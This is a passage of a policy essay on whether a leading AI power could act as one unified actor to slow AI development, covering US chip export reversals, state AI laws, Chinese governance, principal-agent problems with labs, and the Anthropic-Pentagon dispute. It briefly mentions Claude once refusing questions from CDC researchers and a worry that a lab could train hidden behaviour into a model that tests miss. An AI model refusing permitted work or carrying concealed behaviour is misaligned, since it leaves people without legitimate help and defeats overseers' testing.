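When only the United States had the atomic bomb, its officials argued about how to stay ahead. On AI, they have also disagreed about whether to sell China, their main rival, chips that would help it catch up. Most of the chips used to train advanced AI models come from one American company, Nvidia, and the American lead depends partly on how many of them China can get. The single-actor model should fit this case easily, because the president can decide the matter without Congress, one department issues the rules, and almost nobody in Washington wants China to win.

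### Chips for China

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, but in April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it there. This restriction led Nvidia to take $4.5 billion in charges, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. In July the administration said it would grant licences. In August it announced that it would take 15 per cent of the H20's Chinese sales in exchange for the licences, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*.

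That December, Trump said China could buy the H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), but it is much more capable than the H20. The same administration had restricted the H20 on national security grounds eight months earlier.

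| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce says it will drop President Biden's last set of chip rules | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for a 15 per cent share | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales for a 25 per cent share | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts judging H200 applications case by case | Looser |
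| November 2026 | Licence required to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

These reversals don't prove that the government was divided. Bendor and Hammond showed that even a fully unified state can look erratic, and the US government was bargaining with China throughout. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of a deal over rare earths, metals that American factories need and China mostly supplies.

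There was also a real argument for selling. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling older chips would keep China dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. Critics in both parties thought the chips would strengthen China's military and its AI companies. The two sides disagreed about what the sales would do, but Nvidia also had a large financial interest in the decision. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers based in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to July 2026, and credits Huang's lobbying with helping to reverse the 2025 ban.

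Congress had less influence. A 2025 bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first claim on Nvidia's chips. According to an opinion piece in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the bill was dropped from that year's defence legislation after Huang met Trump, though this sequence doesn't prove that the meeting was the cause.

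### Three approvals and a delay

The clearest evidence of division concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Six unnamed senior sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, August and November 2026. On 5 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the heads of three other departments and agencies raised the matter in the Oval Office, where only Lutnick opposed action. Trump told them to "get it done". Lutnick then offered to develop options and come back, but six days later nothing had happened.

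A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and unnamed officials in a feud have reason to exaggerate. But part of the story is on the record. Bessent said on television that four departments and agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the government's trade blacklist for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Mollman's *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that Trump conceded Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing.

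This might be a principal-agent problem, in which a subordinate ignored an order he disliked, or Trump might never have quite decided. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met the president alone and tried to change his mind. Trump later defended the delay as a way to avoid a "blow-up" with China and said he would not dismiss Lutnick. On Krasner's view, Trump had the Commerce Department he wanted. Either way, the president's approval in May gave outsiders almost no basis for predicting what the government would do that summer.

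The Commerce Department moved much faster when the president wanted to loosen the rules. Trump announced the H200 sales on 9 December 2025, and the department changed its licensing policy about five weeks later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then pressed his staff to approve individual sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But the measures against diversion had still not appeared nearly six months after Trump first approved them. A leader with a six-month lead that took this long to start a slowdown would have little or no lead left by the time it began.

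A scandal ended the delay. In late October the *New York Times* reported that Huang had a close relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials believed China had recruited. China denied this, and the Justice Department said in November that it had reached no conclusion. Huang resigned on 12 November, and four days later Commerce published a rule on chips held abroad. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Most exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

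The department that published the rule said the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen. A president can therefore bypass a reluctant department. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), two weeks after the Oval Office meeting.

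The delay affected companies abroad. Chinese firms could not buy the best chips but had been renting them in Southeast Asia, and in 2025 the US Commerce Department said it would not enforce restrictions that might have limited this. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that Commerce now says such rentals had been illegal since 2023. A company that built a Malaysian data centre in 2025 may have relied in good faith on that year's statement and still broken the rules as Commerce now interprets them.

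On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without giving a public reason (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Congress meanwhile began to assert itself. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman said that "our national security was jeopardized", and the senior Democrat asked why the government had let it happen (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated, told the senators that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough (KIOS 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*). Lutnick agreed to a sworn interview on 17 December after the chairman threatened to compel him (Stanciuc 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on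 17 December*).

The AI Overwatch Act, a bill now before Congress, would let Congress block licences for chip sales to countries such as China. Because this veto would apply only to sales, a future president could still tighten the rules alone but could loosen them only if Congress did not object.

### Federal orders and state laws

Policy on domestic labs has been just as unstable. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among many other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without anyone else's agreement because Biden had issued it by executive order.

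The new administration then wanted to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Some of the strongest opposition came from governors in Trump's own Republican Party, who did not want to lose their powers. In December, after Congress declined to put a similar ban in the defence bill, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome.

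States continued to regulate AI themselves. Illinois banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy in August 2025. In September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, days after Trump's order.

A governor does not work for the president, so nobody here was failing to carry out orders. Trump could direct his lawyers to sue, but only Congress or the courts could override a state law. Tsebelis's theory predicts much of this. The executive order had one veto player and did not survive a change of president. The state laws had become the status quo, and removing them all at once required a majority that the president could not assemble, even though his party controlled both chambers.

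These divisions have some benefits for someone who wants a single leader to be careful. California could keep some disclosure rules in force while the White House was removing its own. But a president who wanted the labs to slow down would face similar obstacles if the plan depended on Congress, and the next president could revoke an executive order.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

Political scientists who study how China is governed have mostly doubted that it acts as a single actor, even though it has no independent governors and no opposition party that could win the next election. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg examined how the government decided on large energy projects, including the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the very top was split among many bodies. A province had the same formal rank as a ministry, so neither could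 give the other an order. The water and electricity ministries wanted different things from the dam. So did the provinces upstream, which would lose land, and those downstream, which would get flood protection. A project went ahead only after long bargaining, and could stall for years. This pattern became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

Scholars have found something similar in AI. China's 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that local governments and companies interpret the plan to suit their own economic interests, so foreigners are misled when they read it as a set of commands, as they often do. Many local governments then built AI data centres to attract investment, some of which stood largely idle. In July 2025 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader, publicly asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing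 power and electric cars, suggesting that the provinces were not carrying out a single plan.

Ministries have also disagreed over AI policy. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, proposed strict rules for chatbots, including a duty to guarantee that training data was accurate. Under the final version in July, companies only had to take effective steps to improve their data, and systems that the public could not use were exempt. Several economic ministries also signed the final version. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced how these rules came about, says that academics, companies and rival agencies all had some influence.

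The Chinese government has been more forceful about foreign chips. Chinese internet companies wanted Nvidia's, but the government wanted them to use Chinese ones. In 2026 the United States allowed ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in a limited number in August and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express.

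China was only weakly united on this decision. Its companies disagreed with the policy but mostly complied, at least in public. They could also get computing power through smuggling and foreign rentals, and Beijing seems to have tolerated the rentals. China probably looks more united than it is, because outsiders see less of its internal arguments than of Washington's, where several officials may brief the same reporters in a week.

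### When the leader changes

A united government can still abandon its plan when its leadership changes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people played the governments and companies in an AI race. The facilitators noticed that elections disrupted American strategy over the long term, while China was generally more consistent. This is weak evidence because it comes from three facilitators' impressions of people playing a role, and some players may have expected China to behave that way.

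Better evidence exists on whether leaders matter at all. Leaders often lose power because their country is already in trouble, so a change in policy afterwards may have little to do with the new leader. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. They found that economic growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. A difference of one standard deviation in the quality of the leader changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to constrain the leader, but they could not detect one in democracies.

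The result suggests that when one person can impose a plan, more depends on who that person is. China has been consistent partly because Xi has led it since 2012, so its record is weak evidence of what his successor would do. The result is about economic growth rather than AI policy, though, and a president may change a chip rule overnight without any visible effect on the economy.

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied whether states kept their alliance commitments between the First World War and the end of the Cold War. They recorded whether each new leader depended on different groups in society from the previous one. Non-democracies were more likely to break their alliances after such a change. In democracies the change made much less difference, if any.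 Democratic leaders usually need other people to approve a treaty, and those people may still be there after the leader has gone.

Biden's executive order was easier to undo than a treaty because it had no legislature behind it and no foreign partner who would object when it ended. A unilateral slowdown by a single AI leader would probably resemble the order more than the alliance, unless the leader had made it a law or an agreement with other countries.

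How much turnover matters depends on how long the lead has to last. Suppose a slowdown of *L* months is equally likely to begin at any point in a 48-month presidential term. For any *L* up to 48, the chance that an inauguration falls within it is

*L*/48

The chance that a presidential inauguration falls within a pause of *L* months is *L*/48, or about 6 per cent for three months and 50 per cent for two years. Congress is elected every two years, so the chance that a new Congress arrives during the pause is *L*/24, or about 12 per cent for three months and 100 per cent for two years. Some inaugurations return the same president, so the inauguration figures overstate the chance of a new president. But a lab that dislikes the slowdown can start delaying compliance well before the election if it expects the next president to be friendlier.

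Turnover is therefore a minor objection to the six-month lead in the usual example, but a serious one to Aschenbrenner's hope for a lead of years, because a plan that long has to suit people who are not yet in office. Turnover is already relevant to chip policy. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will probably investigate what the administration knew about Huang, according to NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026).

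### Can a leader impose unity where it counts?

A defender of the single-actor model could accept nearly all of this and still appeal to Krasner's point about attention. A president or party leader can impose unity on the few issues he cares most about, and a slowdown just before superintelligence would surely be one of them.

The chip record gives this reply some support. Once Trump turned his attention to diversion, a new rule appeared within two weeks, though the responsible department had resisted. Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of chips out of the mainland although some of its richest companies wanted them. Both governments were controlling a border, which takes fairly few officials. A pause in training might be similar, since only a few companies have enough chips to train the most powerful models.

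Trump had already paid attention to chips before November. He discussed them with Huang and Xi, and approved action in May and again in August. This did not settle the matter because he sympathized with both sides. He told reporters that one of his two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted a blow-up, and he understood both very well. A president considering a slowdown would probably hear equally good arguments for and against it from people he trusts, and an adviser who disagreed with his decision could ask to see him again the following week.

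He also wanted to override state AI laws but could not in 2025, because the decision was not his to make. Whether a president could sustain a slowdown therefore depends a good deal on its legal form. If he can do it by refusing licences, he has to keep a few officials following his policy and not change his own mind. If he needs new legislation, it must pass both chambers of Congress, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws.

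## Can a government control the labs it relies on?

If the single AI leader were the United States, a president who decided on a slowdown and kept to it would still need private companies to carry it out. These companies employ the researchers, own the models and know the most about what those models can do.

A government that relies on labs faces a principal-agent problem, with itself as principal and the labs as agents. Economists distinguish two sources of trouble, hidden information and hidden action. A lab has hidden information if it knows something the government does not, such as how a model did on a test for dangerous abilities. It can take hidden action if the government cannot see what it is doing, such as how much of its researchers' time goes into safety.

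OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This was a case of hidden information, because the company knew about the breach while the government did not, and Australian officials could not respond during that time.

Governments can require labs to report incidents, but when a lab reports none, the government cannot tell whether it had none or hid them. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a lab 10 in fines and lost business, and that the government has a 20 per cent chance of finding out anyway. The lab saves money by keeping quiet unless being caught would cost it more than 10/0.2, or 50. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, that threshold rises to 500. A duty to report therefore works much better when the government has its own way of finding out, such as inspectors or staff who are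 willing to talk.

### Paying for what can be measured

Hidden action is harder to deal with when the agent has more than one job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. Suppose a lab has ten units of effort to divide between capability and safety. The government can see capability by trying out the model, and pays 1 for each unit. It cannot see safety work and pays nothing for it, but the lab's own staff care about safety and value each unit at 0.5. If the lab does *s* units of safety work, its total reward is

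(10 − *s*) × 1 + 0.5*s* = 10 − 0.5*s*

The reward is highest when *s* is zero, so the lab does no safety work, although it cares about safety and nobody told it to neglect that work.

The government could learn to measure safety and pay for it. Any payment above 0.5 per unit would make safety the better use of the lab's effort. The government could also cut the pay for capability below 0.5. In this simple version, the lab would then switch from doing no safety work to doing only safety work, because each unit of safety is worth as much to it as the last.

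More realistically, the lab might value the first unit of safety at 0.5 and each further unit at 0.05 less. If capability then pays 0.28 per unit, the lab does five units of each. Its reward falls from 10 to 3.4, so the government would have to add a flat fee of 6.6 to leave it as well off as before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, the principal may do best to offer only weak incentives for the easily measured ones. This is why a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

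Measuring safety does not fully solve the problem, because safety involves several tasks. If the government pays for high scores on standard tests, the lab has a reason to spend less time looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A government could do this by funding a separate testing institute with a fixed budget. The institute might find faults in a finished model, but it could not make the lab's engineers build the model carefully, and it would need the lab's cooperation to examine much of the model.

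Reducing the financial reward for capability is difficult for a different reason. The government is rarely a lab's main customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's revenue in February 2026 at an annual rate of $14 billion, so the agreement came to less than 1 per cent of revenue. If the Pentagon had stopped rewarding capability, Anthropic's other customers would have continued to do so.

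### From contracts to nationalisation

A government that wants more control than a contract gives can choose among several instruments.

| Instrument | What the government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Buy a service on agreed terms | The lab can refuse the terms |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Set the work, and stop it | Staff still know more than officials |
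| Procurement ban | Take away the government's business | A lab with many other customers can do without it |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign users quickly | Training at home can mostly continue |
| Defense Production Act | Put its own orders ahead of other customers' | It may not be able to make a lab change its model |
| Outside auditors | Learn some of what the lab knows | Findings matter little without a penalty |
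| Nationalisation | Own the weights and the chips | Researchers can resign |

No contract can specify what should happen in every situation. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that this is why ownership matters: the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. A government may use a rented model for years just as it would use one it owned. But if it wants something the contract doesn't mention, the lab that owns the model gets to decide.

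Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories are a compromise in which the government owns the site, equipment and designs, while a university or company employs the staff. The United States has run its nuclear weapons laboratories this way since the Second World War. AT&T managed one of them, Sandia, from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom would recommend, because the company's pay gave it no reason to rush. In 2006 the government handed Los Alamos to a consortium that could earn much larger fees for good performance. In 2014 a panel set up by Congress recommended that the laboratories return to fixed fees.

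Los Alamos also shows that a laboratory of this kind can stop. In July 2004 its director, Pete Nanos, halted almost all work there after a laser injured a student's eye and two classified disks appeared to be missing. Some of the work did not restart until 2005, so the halt lasted about as long as the six-month pause usually given as an example. Investigators found that the disks had never existed, and Nanos, whom many of the scientists resented, left in 2005. But Nanos ran the laboratory for its contractor, so he had no private company's investors to persuade, and he had little reason to fear that a rival would overtake Los Alamos during the halt. Public ownership had not prevented rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore.

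The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Congress wrote it with goods like steel and machine parts in mind. A factory can fill an army order with the same truck it sells to farmers, but a lab might have to retrain a model or give up its conditions on how customers use it, and it is unclear whether the law could force a lab to do either.

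Nationalisation would give the government ownership of the model, although a president probably could not do it alone. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A government that did take over a lab would still face hidden information and hidden action, since the same researchers would be doing the same work. They could also leave, as Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944.

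### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government used or threatened to use most of these instruments against one company. The dispute began with a contract from July 2025, when the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human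 decision. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or stop the model from answering them, so it had no technical way to enforce these limits and faced a hidden-action problem of its own.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over the wording by email for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

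Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that the consequences of a mistake were too serious. On surveillance, it argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. It also considered the two limits essential to its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

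The Pentagon thought that the law and elected leaders should set limits on the military, and that a supplier should not add its own. It also worried about what a restricted model might do in a crisis. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic could reply that it had never tried to block a particular operation, but an officer planning an attack has good reason to dislike a rule that might require calling the company for an exception.

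In Grossman and Hart's terms, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide matters that the contract and the law left open. The Pentagon wanted to make all of these decisions, while Anthropic wanted to reserve two for itself.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as a necessity and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide it without the limits.

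Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close here".

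Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had issued his two designations under different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, the judge in California, suspended Trump's order and one of the designations. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. The court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

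Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) cited a Politico report that a Commerce Department centre was testing Mythos, though Reuters could not immediately confirm this. Judge Lin had by then suspended the ban. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos.

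### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two related models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, in collaboration with the government, and Fable 5 went to the public. Three days later, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep both models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic turned both off for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which of them were foreign nationals.

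The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored both models. Some analysts thought the controls were meant to keep Mythos away from the Chinese government. Others complained that nobody outside the department could tell how it had reached its decisions. Ten days before the controls began, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for evaluating advanced models.

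These 18 days may matter more to the question of a slowdown than the quarrel with the Pentagon. One department, acting without Congress, got Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from everyone. The company had refused to sign a contract, but it obeyed a legal order and went further than the order required. A president therefore seems to have a quick way to stop the release of a dangerous model.

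Stopping the training of a model would be harder. The controls covered access, and a company that has turned off a model for customers can keep working on the next one. A ban on access by any foreign national, read literally, might also cover a lab's own foreign researchers, which would disrupt its work considerably. But it would be a crude way to order a pause, and American researchers could continue.

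### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, because it had no access to a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

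The government then fell back on a fear that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. This fear is reasonable in principle, because training is a clear case of hidden action and tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, but it applies to every lab. Lin found that the government had singled out Anthropic largely for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond, and that the law Hegseth had used was about sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic lost only one of its five main claims, the claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, as a Mondaq (2026) summary explains.

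On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that this second law, passed in 2018, did not require bad intent. The Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern that Claude might fail when soldiers depended on it. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice, as the older one did.

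Both courts considered the same two incidents. Claude had once refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The appeals court took the incidents as evidence that the Pentagon's worry was reasonable.

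The rulings are partly compatible, since a company can be an unsuitable supplier without being a saboteur. But they conflict over the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing speech, while the majority in Washington thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term the government considered essential.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,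 expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On 27 October, during this litigation, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies for federal agencies, announced a 40 per cent discount on Claude for federal, state and local bodies. Business Today (2026) reports that the deal includes versions for sensitive but unclassified work and has no minimum purchase. The deal does not affect the Pentagon's designation.

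### An agent that could refuse

Principal-agent theory assumes that an agent will accept a contract only if it is at least as good as the agent's best alternative. Anthropic had a very good alternative to accepting the Pentagon's terms, since refusing them put at risk about $100 million a year out of annualized revenue of $14 billion.

Hegseth tried to change this calculation with his order to military contractors. If every company that sold to the military had to drop Anthropic, refusal would cost Anthropic far more than one contract. The company told the court that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, and Lin had suspended the ban within a month. By May the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year.

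By 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems. This weakens the claim that the government depended on Anthropic, although a separate Congressional Research Service paper (2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model.

If a single lab led and no other company had a comparable model, the Pentagon could no longer threaten to go elsewhere. It would have to accept the lab's terms or try to take the lab over. The lab would have more power to refuse the government, which would then have more reason to take that power away. People who want one American lab far ahead of the rest, under the guidance of the US government, are therefore asking for an arrangement in which each side can do the other more harm.

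In this dispute, Anthropic kept restrictions that the government wanted it to drop. Another lab could likewise reject a slowdown the government wanted, though the June export controls suggest that refusing would be harder if the government issued a legal order.

### A principal made of several bodies

Principal-agent theory usually assumes a single principal with clear goals. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon wanted no restrictions, the Commerce Department wanted for 18 days to keep the company's two newest models from foreigners, and civilian agencies wanted to use Claude. Economists call having several principals "common agency," and it can worsen an agent's incentives even when every principal behaves sensibly.

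In the ten-unit example with constant values, suppose a civilian agency learns to measure safety work and pays the lab 0.4 per unit for it. Each unit of safety work is then worth 0.9 to the lab, which already valued it at 0.5. A defence department that pays 1 per unit for capability still gets all ten units. If the civilian agency raises its payment to 0.6, the defence department can raise its own to 1.2, in which case the government spends more and the lab still does no safety work.

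Division within the government does not explain every contradiction in its treatment of Anthropic. A single tough negotiator might have threatened the company with two opposite punishments while still offering it a contract. Lin found it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public. A unified government could also decide that Claude is suitable for office work but not for weapons, which would reconcile the October discount with the Pentagon's ban.

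The whole sequence is harder to explain as a single plan. Trump declared in February that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but eight months later the government was negotiating discounts with the company. Lin's ruling made this legally easier but did not oblige anyone to buy. Even the Pentagon has been slow to carry out its own decision. Steptoe notes that in October, seven months after the designation, the Pentagon still had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

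The courts allowed one ban and struck down another, so judges with no AI policy of their own partly determined the government's policy towards Anthropic. A lab ordered to slow down could also ask a court to suspend the order, and even a few weeks of uncertainty would use up a good part of a three-month pause.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

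Auditors could still reduce hidden information, depending on what they examine. An audit of internal controls normally establishes whether a company has procedures and follows them. A lab could pass such an audit even if its procedures failed to catch a dangerous model. If labs choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will also have some reason to be lenient.

A lab that failed its audit would face no fine under the accord, but it might lose customers and would have to consider how Trump might react. Events in the spring of 2026 showed that an angry president can do a company a good deal of harm before a court stops him, so a lab might keep its promises out of caution. But this threat depends on who is president and what mood he is in. He would also punish labs for whatever displeases him, which may have little to do with safety.

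Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). A president cannot give an official new powers over private companies just by appointing him, because Congress has to grant them. Clayton can ask the labs for information and urge other officials to act, but the Commerce Department would still have to impose any export controls and the Pentagon would still have to write its own contracts.

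The Force might be more useful for getting these departments to agree on what they want from a lab before they approach it. A new title alone wouldn't achieve that, since the Commerce Department went months without acting on Trump's own approvals over chip smuggling. Three weeks after Clayton's appointment, the GSA was offering agencies cheaper access to Claude while the Pentagon was still enforcing its ban.

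## Who decides inside an AI lab when its people disagree?

A government that wants a lab to slow down normally deals with its chief executive or board, and assumes they can speak for everyone else there. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

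### A board that answered to nobody

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. It announced at the time that the nonprofit would govern the company and that the company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, investors and employees all signed an agreement accepting the nonprofit's charitable purposes and its board's control. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, owned a minority share of a subsidiary and had no seat on the board.

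Three of the six directors were co-founders: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to *Non-profit motives*, a press article from that month, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members, and the board decided whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The board's duty was to humanity and not to the investors, and few company boards have had as much legal freedom to put caution ahead of profit.

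### Five days in November

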